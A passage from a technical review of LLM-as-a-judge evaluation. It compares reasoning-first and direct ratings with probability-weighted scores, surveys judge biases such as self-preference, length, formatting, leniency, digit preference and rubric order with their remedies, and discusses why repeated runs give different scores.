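*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured the narrowing in models that rate emotions in videos. For each video, it computed the most probable rating's share of the total probability on rating tokens. With reasoning turned on, this share was typically very close to 1 in all three reasoning models. One of them, a Qwen3-Omni model, had a more balanced distribution with reasoning turned off.

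### Two experiments with opposite results

Wang, Zhang and Choi found the same narrowing when they compared prompts with and without reasoning. They converted GPT-4o's ratings of single answers on RewardBench to a scale from 0 to 1. The spread of the score distribution was 0.039 with reasoning (about a third of a point on their nine-point scale) and 0.103 without it (a little under one point).

For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning also lowered the accuracy:

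| Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench | Mode | Mean | Lead of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 3.1 points |
| Without reasoning | 72.2% | 79.3% | 7.1 points |

The mean's lead shrank by more than half, as we would expect if the distributions narrowed. But the mode also lost 2.6 points, and narrowing around the same peak would not change the mode. Llama's analyses must therefore have changed some of its ratings, either to worse values or into ties.

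Wang, Zhang and Choi report an exception to the pattern in pairwise ranking, where the judge model sees both answers and ranks them. They tried only one reasoning prompt and didn't average over several analyses. The 79.3% comes from a full score distribution, while the 72.7% comes from what was left of that distribution after one analysis, so the comparison doesn't show how well Llama would do if its scores were averaged over several analyses.

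Jia and colleagues found that reasoning helped on task-oriented dialogue. They had Falcon-7B-instruct write ratings of user satisfaction from 1 to 5 for internal Amazon conversations. They counted ratings of 3 or lower as unsatisfactory for the last two columns below.

| Order | Spearman | Pearson | Unsatisfactory dialogues identified | Satisfactory dialogues identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating first | 0.10 | 0.07 | 100% | 1% |
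| Analysis first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 86% | 39% |

When Falcon gave its rating before its analysis, it rated nearly every dialogue 3 or lower. Putting the analysis first made it use more of the scale, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.23.

The analysis-first prompt also lists four aspects to consider: the user's goal, the user's feedback, the system's response and the system's feedback. The rating-first prompt has no such list, so some of the gain may come from pointing the model to the right evidence. Jia and colleagues attribute the gain to consistency, because ratings written first didn't always match the explanations after them, but a rating can match its analysis and still be wrong.

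The two experiments may conflict partly because the models performed so differently without an analysis, and partly because the tasks differ. Falcon's ratings were almost useless without an analysis, so adding one could hardly make them worse, whereas Llama was already right in most cases. A judge model can check step by step whether a user got what they asked for, since the evidence is in the transcript, but a small model's short critique can easily go wrong on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions.

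The effect of reasoning first also depends on how the score is taken from the model. Jia and colleagues used only written ratings, which a narrower distribution doesn't harm. Llama's largest loss, 6.6 points, was in the mean. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers for each score, so when the model wrote an analysis first, their scores kept the variation between analyses that would be lost in a single run.

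### When weighting still helps after an analysis

*TRACT* shows that the mean and the mode do not always converge. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B to write an analysis and then a rating from 1 to 5, and compared the written ratings with probability-weighted ones from the same model. Averaged over four test sets, the Pearson correlation with the reference scores was 0.521 for the written ratings and 0.617 for the probability-weighted ones. On MT-Bench, which consists of multi-turn conversations, the correlations were 0.435 and 0.517.

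The training data may explain why the probabilities remained informative. The analyses came from an earlier version of the model, but the target scores came from GPT-4, so an analysis sometimes supported a different score from the target. A model can learn from such examples not to rely entirely on the analysis. The prediction errors support this explanation. A model trained on GPT-4's own analyses predicted the target scores from them with a root mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.45 for a model trained on the self-written analyses.

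Sampling could also explain some of the gap. *TRACT* describes ordinary inference as sampling both the analysis and the score. If the program drew the rating token at random, the written ratings contain noise that a weighted average avoids.

*TRACT* also compared models trained with and without reasoning. For models with ordinary training that wrote their ratings, reasoning raised the average correlation from 0.488 to 0.557. For models trained to give accurate weighted averages, the increase was smaller, from 0.623 to 0.650. So the weighted score without reasoning had a higher correlation than the written rating with reasoning.

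To compute a weighted score after an analysis, the program has to find the rating token in a long text. In *TRACT*, every training analysis ends with "So the overall score is", which marks where the rating follows. Developers who prompt a model instead of training it can ask for a similar fixed phrase, but they should check that the model writes it.

### Reasoning models as judges

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. They are generally better judges than models that answer immediately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports 84.45% accuracy with reasoning and 75.57% without on M-RewardBench, a multilingual set of preference pairs. It also reports that the reasoning judges were more robust to biases.

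There is less evidence on conversations. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judge models on SummEval, where people gave the reference scores, and on MT-Bench, where larger language models did. Phi-4 ranked first on SummEval, with a Spearman correlation of 0.520, but ninth on MT-Bench, with 0.215. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked fourth on SummEval and first on MT-Bench, with 0.570. Reasoning may help with multi-turn conversations, or it may instead have made the small models agree more with the large ones. The MT-Bench results therefore don't show that a reasoning judge is closer to human ratings of dialogue.

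The rating-token probabilities of reasoning models are less useful than their ratings. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) had three such models compare pairs of translations or answers and vote for one or a tie. After each analysis, the probability was concentrated on one of the three possible votes. The probabilities of the analyses also varied little, so weighting the votes by likelihood added almost nothing.

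*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) encountered the same problem with multiple-choice questions. It set out to compare token probabilities with the confidence that models stated in words, but once the reasoning had named an answer, the probability of that answer's token was strongly biased. That probability mostly measures whether the model repeats its own conclusion rather than whether the conclusion is right.

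A developer could instead ask the judge model to state its probabilities. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model compared 490 pairs of answers, and most of its token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. The probabilities it stated were less extreme and closer to how often each answer won, with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities. But a smaller error doesn't guarantee a better ranking, and in Thelwall and Yang's test, stated probabilities did worse than ordinary ratings.

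### Averaging over several analyses

The variation between analyses is still available to anyone who runs the judge model several times. Each run must sample a new analysis as well as a new rating. With K analyses, the score is

score = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_s p(s | analysis k) · s

If the interface doesn't return probabilities, the program can average the K written ratings. In the example above, the standard error with 12 runs is 0.27 for weighted ratings and 0.28 for written ones. Using the probabilities makes little difference there because each analysis already determines the rating.

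Probability-weighted scores matter more if the model is still uncertain after its analysis. In *TRACT*, more analyses per item improved the written ratings of a model with ordinary training but hardly changed the scores of a model trained for weighted averages. The second model did better with one analysis than the first did with several.

The temperature should be high enough for the analyses to differ. On SummEval, Chiang and Lee's average correlation fell from 0.523 at temperature 1 to 0.446 at temperature 0.3 when the judge wrote its analysis before the rating, but only from 0.498 to 0.485 when it explained the rating afterward. The runs at 0.3 used five answers per item instead of 20, which may account for part of the drop, though Chiang and Lee found that using more than five answers made little difference.

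How the program combines the runs can matter as much as their number. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared a majority vote with a method that uses all the vote counts, so that it can tell a 5-to-4 result from a 9-to-0 one. From the votes for A and B, it computes

s = ½ · log((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

This gives 0.09 for 5 to 4 and 1.15 for 9 to 0. A second number measures how common ties are among the votes. A small statistical model, fitted to human-labelled examples (typically about 50 to 100), converts the two numbers into probabilities for A, B and a tie. The method then chooses the verdict with the lowest expected error. These are its accuracies with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

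| Task | Majority vote, 4 runs | Majority vote, 12 runs | All counts, 4 runs | All counts, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| Chinese–English translation | 51.5% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 60.7% |

On factuality and safety, extra runs made the majority vote slightly worse. The correct verdict was a tie in 53% of the factuality pairs, but the majority vote was a tie in only about 6%. More runs make the most common vote more stable, but they can't correct for a judge model that rarely outputs a tie. On most tasks, the gains from using all the counts levelled off at around 12 runs.

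Dadkhahi and colleagues didn't test dialogue or numerical ratings. An average of written ratings uses all the counts, so it avoids the main weakness of a majority vote. A small set of human ratings can still improve the average if the judge model is too strict or too generous.

The cost grows almost in proportion to the number of runs. Under the earlier assumptions for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1,440 Topical-Chat ratings cost about $7 with one run each and $86 with 12, or $57 with 12 if the prompt is cached. The runs are independent, so doing them in parallel need not take much longer than doing one. A developer can first try 12 runs on a few dozen replies. If the ratings rarely change between runs, one run per reply is enough.

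## Biases that affect both kinds of score

Averaging the possible ratings separates replies that would otherwise get the same digit, but it can't correct a score distribution that is centred too high or too low. If a judge model overrates long replies, the mean for a long reply is too high, and the most probable rating may be too high as well.

### How a small bias changes each score

Suppose reply A is slightly better than reply B, but the judge model has a small undeserved preference for B.

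| Reply | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written rating | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 4 | 4.05 |
| B without the bias | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 | 4.00 |
| B with the bias | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.10 |

Both replies get a written 4, so the bias has no effect on direct scoring. With weighted scores, it puts B ahead of A.

When a judge is nearly split between two ratings, a small bias can change the written rating more than the probability-weighted mean. Suppose the judge gives a reply a probability of 0.52 for a 3 and 0.48 for a 4. It writes 3, and the mean is 3.48. A bias that moves 0.10 of the probability from 3 to 4 raises the mean only to 3.58 but changes the written rating to 4.

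Over many replies, a bias affects the average of both kinds of score about equally. If replies lie at all distances from the boundaries between digits, an upward bias of 0.10 raises roughly one direct rating in ten by a whole point, so a chatbot's average score rises by about 0.10 with either method. Few studies have measured the same bias with both methods, so this arithmetic is often the only way to judge which method the bias affects more.

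### Self-preference

A judge model shows self-preference if it rates its own text above equally good text from other sources. The best-known early evidence comes from a related case, where GPT-4 judged text by GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues took news summaries by GPT-3.5 and by freelance writers, which annotators had already compared, and grouped them by whether the annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred the GPT-3.5 summary, or judged the two equally good. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries a higher average G-Eval score in all three groups.

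The averages all lay between 3.75 and 4, so they differed by less than a quarter of a point. With single written ratings, many of these differences would probably have appeared as ties.

Liu and colleagues caution that the three groups may not differ much in true quality, because the annotators' agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07, barely above chance. The experiment shows that GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5's summaries, but not that those summaries deserved lower scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when writing and judging, and they call the study preliminary.

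Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had eight language models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a collection of user conversations with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with the human vote in 94.5% of cases where people had preferred its own reply, but in only 42.5% of cases where they had preferred the other reply. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

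That figure probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's reply is truly better in 90% of pairs and human votes are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, so its bias score would be 0.49 even with no self-preference.

Judge models can favor their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this by having judges decide whether outputs met requirements that a program could verify, so the judges' decisions could be checked. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly mark it as met if the output was their own. On HealthBench, a set of medical chats with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up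 to 10 points.

For direct ratings, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated self-preference from quality and general leniency. Leaving out smaller terms, their model is:

judge's rating = judge's general level + β × human rating + γ (if the judge wrote the reply) + λ (if a related model wrote it)

Here γ is the judge's preference for its own replies and λ is its preference for replies from its model family. The data included chat prompts from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, summaries and other tasks. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own replies and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own replies. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a small preference could change a ranking.

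Judges probably prefer their own replies because the text is familiar to them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model (it is e raised to the negative average log-probability per token), and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges whose perplexities they could compute favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, most of these judges treated their own replies and other models' replies alike. Self-preference may therefore be largely a form of likelihood bias. This explanation remains untested for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias score, because it didn't provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

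Written ratings also favor low-perplexity text. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, compared with 6.36 for those that experts rated 5. The averages for summaries rated 2 were 8.15 when GPT-4 gave the rating and 6.80 when experts did.

Perplexity explains only part of a judge's preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers in different languages, found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity, so that difference accounts for about 9 to 16% of the variation in preference.

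Results on dialogue are also mixed. *DialogueForge* (2025), which has models imitate people talking to a chatbot, tried judges besides GPT-4o and concluded that GPT-4o didn't systematically favour its own output. Agreement between judges is weak evidence, though, because they may prefer the same style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that response style affects self-preference and listed dialogue among the tasks that still need study.

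Using a judge from a different model family than the chatbot may not be enough to prevent self-preference. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of written feedback in education, cites evidence that the bias persists with a different model as judge. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Reply length and formatting

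Length biases a score when the judge model rewards padding as much as information. Longer replies can deserve higher ratings because they often contain more information, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites work that attributes most of their advantage with judge models to this extra information.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested for length bias with 50 pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other, and an unbiased judge should call a tie. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The formatting score is calculated the same way, as the share for the answer with headings, lists and other markdown minus the share for the one without, in pairs with identical content.

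| Judge model | Preference for longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the length score has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five judges. In a smaller check, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of cases, and the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. A developer comparing a chatbot that uses lists with one that doesn't may want to remove the formatting first.

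Judge models and people both favour longer replies, so a judge model is at fault only to the extent that its preference is stronger than people's. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of multi-turn spoken dialogue, the length bias was 17.3% for judge models and 12.9% for people. *AudioJudge* (2025) used spoken versions of Chatbot Arena conversations and found that judge models significantly favoured the longer of two replies that people had rated equal. This hardly changed the ranking of systems, because such ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favour particular systems. The bias would matter more if one chatbot consistently gave longer replies than another.

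These four results come from side-by-side comparisons, which may exaggerate how much the biases affect single ratings. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers superficial features that judges like. This reversed about 35% of preferences in direct comparisons but only 9% when answers were scored separately. Coarse ratings may have hidden some smaller shifts, so weighted scores could be more vulnerable than the 9% suggests.

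One way to reduce length bias is to compare only replies of similar length. When replies are rated separately, a developer can check whether the judge's rating minus the human rating rises with length.

### Leniency

Leniency means that a judge model's ratings are too high overall. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested for it in replies to people seeking mental-health support. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave direct ratings from 1 to 5 on seven criteria to ten replies for each of 1,000 conversations. The judges systematically rated the replies higher than three experts with psychiatric training did. Their ratings were most reliable for guidance and informativeness, less precise for empathy, and partly unreliable for safety and relevance.

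Badawi and colleagues measured consistency and absolute agreement separately. A judge that rates every reply too high by the same amount still ranks chatbots correctly, but it passes too many replies if the developer requires a minimum rating of 4.

Newer judges' biases differ in both direction and size. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five judges scored answers above the human experts' average, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points below it. Grok 4.3 had the smallest average error of these four because its errors in both directions mostly cancelled out. Its typical error on single answers was the largest. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave higher average ratings than the other four judges on all five criteria. By contrast,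 Rao and Callison-Burch's judges were stricter than people on most of their dialogue sets.

Averaging can change how lenient a judge looks, but it doesn't remove the leniency. Suppose a reply deserves a 5 out of 5, and the judge gives a 5 a probability of 0.8 and a 4 a probability of 0.2. The written rating is correct, but the mean is 4.8. Similarly, a reply that deserves a 1 might get a mean of 1.2. Weighted scores therefore look stricter for excellent replies and more lenient for terrible ones, even if the most probable rating is always right. A correction that a developer works out from written ratings may not suit weighted scores.

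Worked examples can bring a judge's threshold for acceptable work closer to people's. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges on chart editing, adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's specificity, the share of faulty results it correctly rejected, from 64.0% to 84.3%, and GPT-5.2's from 69.6% to 82.5%. Two smaller models gained about 4 points each, and a model trained specifically as a judge didn't improve.

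### Preference for particular digits

Ratings cluster partly because models tend to give some digits more often than others, regardless of the text. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias to alignment, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. The study compared four open models before and after alignment, mainly on rating translations and grammar corrections. The aligned models' scores clustered heavily around 8 on a 0–9 scale. Each score was the average of ten sampled ratings, so averaging did not remove the bias.

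Alignment still made most models better judges. On translations, the correlation with human ratings rose in 24 of 28 combinations of model and language pair. All four drops came from Gemma 7B, whose scores were the most concentrated in those cases. Sato and colleagues tried changing the temperature, calibrating the scores and changing the score range. The last worked best, but they have no general rule for choosing the range.

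On long scales, the most common scores are often round numbers. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, models rating summaries from 1 to 100 gave 90 and 95 far more often than 92, and almost never went below 60. GPT-4's average Kendall correlation was 0.383 using single ratings and 0.379 using averages of ten, so averaging did not improve it.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the preference by asking the judge model for random numbers. They then adjust the raw score of each rating token by

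λ · (log(1/n) − log p_random)

where n is the number of possible ratings, p_random is how often the model picks that number at random, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model using a 0–4 scale picks 4 at random 40% of the time and 3 the expected 20%. With λ at 1, the correction halves the weight of 4 and leaves 3 unchanged. If the judge gives a reply probabilities of 0.45 for a 3 and 0.55 for a 4, these become about 0.62 and 0.38. The mean falls from 3.55 to 3.38, while the most probable rating falls from 4 to 3, so digit preference can do more damage to a written rating.

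Asato and colleagues tested only weighted scores. These are the average Spearman correlations over five small open judges, using random-number prompts that included the rating task:

| Task | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 |

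Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.075 to 0.470. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. On chatbot answers, the task closest to dialogue, most judges gave too many 3s, but they rarely chose 3 when asked for a random number. The correction therefore made a 3 even more likely.

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reduces a judge model's preference for certain digits by subtracting a multiple of a smaller model's log-probability for each rating from the judge's own. The smaller model comes from the same family and has similar digit preferences but little ability to judge, so the subtraction removes mostly the preference. Fujinuma tested written ratings of summary coherence on four five-point scales, from 0–4 to 3–7. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama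 3.1 8B and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5 14B. On the usual 1–5 scale, Llama improved from 0.309 to 0.390, but Qwen hardly changed. The method needs token probabilities from both models, so it mainly suits open models.

### Prompt wording and the order of the rubric

More detailed prompts can lower all the ratings. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), one model's answers to exam questions averaged 7.04 with a minimal prompt and 6.6 with a detailed rubric. Scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable, whether they are direct ratings or probability-weighted scores.

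The layout of the rubric also affects scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* counts how many direct ratings change when the prompt lists the levels from 5 down to 1, puts them in random order, or replaces the digits with letters or Roman numerals. On MT-Bench's multi-turn conversations, these changes altered 20% to 28% of GPT-4o's ratings. Roman numerals altered 52% of Qwen3-32B's ratings. However, many ratings can change while the order of the replies stays much the same, and Qwen3-32B's Spearman correlation with GPT-4.1's scores rose slightly, from 0.696 to 0.716.

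Not all these changes are due to the layout, because judges also change some ratings when they receive the same prompt twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, separate the two effects. They reverse the scale so that 1 means excellent, then convert each rating back by subtracting it from the sum of the lowest and highest ratings. On a 1–10 scale, a 3 becomes an 8. The table shows how often a judge gave an MT-Bench reply the same direct rating as before:

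| Judge model | Same prompt again | Reversed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 69.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.4% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64.3% | 52.3% |

Reversing the rating scale lowered judges' agreement with their earlier ratings in 34 of 35 combinations of seven judges and five datasets. After the reversal, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 agreed with their earlier ratings about equally often, but Gemma 4's agreement fell much further because it is more consistent when the scale stays the same.

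As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the normal rating with the one converted back from the reversed scale. They found that this didn't reduce agreement with human judgments. Averaging can cancel a preference for high numbers, but not leniency. Suppose a reply deserves a 6 and the judge always writes a number one point too high. It writes 7 on the normal scale. On the reversed scale, the right number is 5, so it writes 6, which converts back to 5. The average is 6, which is correct. If the judge is lenient instead, it picks the description one level too good on both scales, and the average is 7.

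Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, explain the effect of rubric order by comparing a rubric to a multiple-choice question, where some models favour the first option and others the last. They rotated the rubric's five levels so that each appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position in 26.2% of cases and the first in 18.9%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first in 23.2% and the last in 17.5%. Across their tests with several candidate replies, changing only the order of the levels changed the top-ranked reply for 15% to 41% of prompts.

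Averaging ratings over ten orders improved the correlation with human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. For GPT-OSS-20B, it gave a Pearson correlation on summaries 0.083 higher than ten ratings in a fixed order did. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain. Xu and colleagues had human ratings only for stories and summaries, so the gain on dialogue is unknown. When one prompt asks for ratings on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affects the ratings.

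*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* instead recommends adding a reference answer that deserves the top rating. This gave some of the highest correlations with human ratings on general instructions. The one-to-many problem makes this riskier for dialogue, because a judge might penalise a good reply for differing from the reference.

### Order of presentation

When a judge model compares two replies, it may favour one because of its position in the prompt. This bias doesn't arise when the judge rates each reply in a separate call, because the prompt contains no other reply. It can still arise if a developer has the judge rate several replies in one call to save money.

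Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 towards the first reply in all five judges. But the test used pairs of identical replies, which are easy to recognise as ties, so the bias may be larger for replies that differ but are equally good. In *MTalk-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first reply by 4.74%, while people slightly favoured the second.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the model compare the two replies twice, in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. Soumik combined this with a rubric and a written analysis, which raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Swapping alone raised Flash's agreement by 4.7 points. Part of these gains may come from the additional ties, since the human labels include ties too.

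### Remedies and the scores behind them

None of these tests applied a remedy to both written and probability-weighted ratings:

| Remedy | Target | Scores in the test | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several judges (Pombal and colleagues) | Self-preference | Written yes/no verdicts | Checks of individual requirements |
| Worked examples (*ChartJudgeBench*) | Leniency | Accept/reject verdicts | Chart editing |
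| Different score range (Sato and colleagues) | Digit preference | Averages of ten sampled ratings | Mainly translations and grammar corrections |
| Random-number correction (Asato and colleagues) | Digit preference | Weighted | Chatbot answers, summaries, sentence pairs |
| Subtracting a smaller model (Fujinuma) | Digit preference | Direct | Summaries |
| Reversed scale (Kim and colleagues) | Preference for high or low numbers | Direct | Five datasets, including multi-turn chat |
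| Several rubric orders (Xu and colleagues) | Rubric order | Direct, averaged over orders | Stories and summaries |
| Top-rated reference answer (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) | Unstable ratings | Direct | General instructions |
| Swapped replies (Soumik) | Order of presentation | Side-by-side verdicts | Multi-turn chat |

Developers can also apply some of the remedies for direct ratings to probability-weighted scores. On a reversed 1–10 scale, for example, a program can subtract the weighted mean from 11, just as it would subtract a direct rating. If the interface returns token probabilities, the program can compute both kinds of score from the same output, so a developer can test a remedy on both without paying for more calls.

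## Repeatability of scores and calibration of probabilities

A judge model's scores are repeatable if it gives the same item the same score each time. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the corresponding ratings are right. A judge can have one property without the other. For example, if it gives every reply a 4 with a probability of 0.99, its scores hardly ever change, but the probabilities are badly wrong if people rate only half of those replies a 4.

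### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same score

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still change between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the program adds from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

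Rounding alone would give the same error in every run. The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split up its sums differently when the batch size changes (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes an article in which the company Thinking Machines Lab identifies this varying load as the main cause of differences between runs.

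Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran open models 50 times on the same prompts while varying the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, but those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The raw scores varied about equally everywhere, so the difference comes from softmax. With two possible tokens, a small change d in the gap between their raw scores changes a probability p by about

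p · (1 − p) · d

If d is 0.04, a probability of 0.50 moves by 0.01 and a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0004.

A small change in the probabilities, like a small bias, is most likely to change the written rating when the top two ratings are almost equally probable. If the probabilities of a 4 and a 3 change from 0.502 and 0.498 to 0.497 and 0.503, the written rating drops from 4 to 3, while the weighted score only drops from 3.502 to 3.497. Such near-ties are rare, so most written ratings stay the same, while most weighted scores change slightly.

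Repeatability also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the top token's probability had a typical standard deviation between runs of 0.002 to 0.005 in the common BF16 format and below 0.001 in FP16, which keeps more digits.

Commercial interfaces can vary more than this. Thelwall and Yang sent GPT-4o-mini the same journal article five times. Four answers had identical wording and a score of 3, but the probability of a 4 was 8% in two and 18% in the other two. This gave weighted scores of 3.08 and 3.18, so direct scoring was more repeatable in this case. A jump between exactly two values looks more like the result of two server configurations than of random rounding, but Thelwall and Yang didn't investigate the cause.

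When the judge writes an analysis before scoring, a tiny numerical difference can change an early word. The rest of the analysis may then take a different direction, and either kind of score can change by a point or more.

Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size removes much of the variation. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), programs for serving models have begun to include this feature. Developers who run an open judge model may be able to switch it on, but users of a commercial interface depend on the provider to do so.

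### Agreement between repeated runs

Sampling at a higher temperature adds far more variation than rounding does. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same news summaries agreed less with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587) than ratings from different human annotators did (0.659).

Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate chatbot answers ten times each at temperature 0.7. For the most consistent models, 70% to 80% of the ratings matched the most frequent one for that answer. For Llama 8B and Prometheus 2 7B, only 40% to 50% did.

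Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tested three open judge models on summaries and on multi-turn conversations from MT-Bench. For the summaries, the judges decided whether each one was consistent with its article. For the conversations, they chose the better of two chatbots or called a tie. Each judge ran three times with the same prompts and settings. The values are Krippendorff's alpha:

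| Judge model | With itself, summaries | With itself, conversations | With people, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.628 | 0.507 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 0.426 |

All three models were less consistent on conversations. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of them. Agreement among the human raters was 0.478, also well below the usual target of 0.8.

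Haldar and Hockenmaier's results give little support to their conclusion that turning off sampling makes the judges worse. On the summaries, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average of single sampled runs, and none of these gaps was larger than the standard deviation between runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Alpha can be low even when few ratings change. Suppose a judge gives 95% of replies a 5 and the rest a 4, and two runs agree on 92% of the replies. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so alpha is only about 0.16. This may be why all three judges had very low alphas for the fluency of summaries, since most modern summaries are fluent. Developers should report the share of identical ratings as well as alpha.

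For numerical ratings, a standard formula estimates how reliable an average of k runs is when a single run has reliability r:

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

If we treat GPT-4's alpha of 0.587 as r, the reliability of one run, the predicted reliability is 0.81 for the average of three runs and 0.93 for the average of ten. However, a more repeatable score doesn't always correlate better with human ratings. On a 1–10 scale, the average of ten GPT-4 ratings at temperature 1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.389 with human ratings, compared with 0.428 for one rating at temperature 0. On a 1–5 scale, averaging raised the correlation from 0.339 to 0.397, probably in part because it broke ties.

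### Stored scores and new model versions

Developers often compare a chatbot's new scores with scores from months earlier. If the judge model has changed since then, the difference in scores reflects changes in both the chatbot and the judge. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" field that helps users notice such changes.

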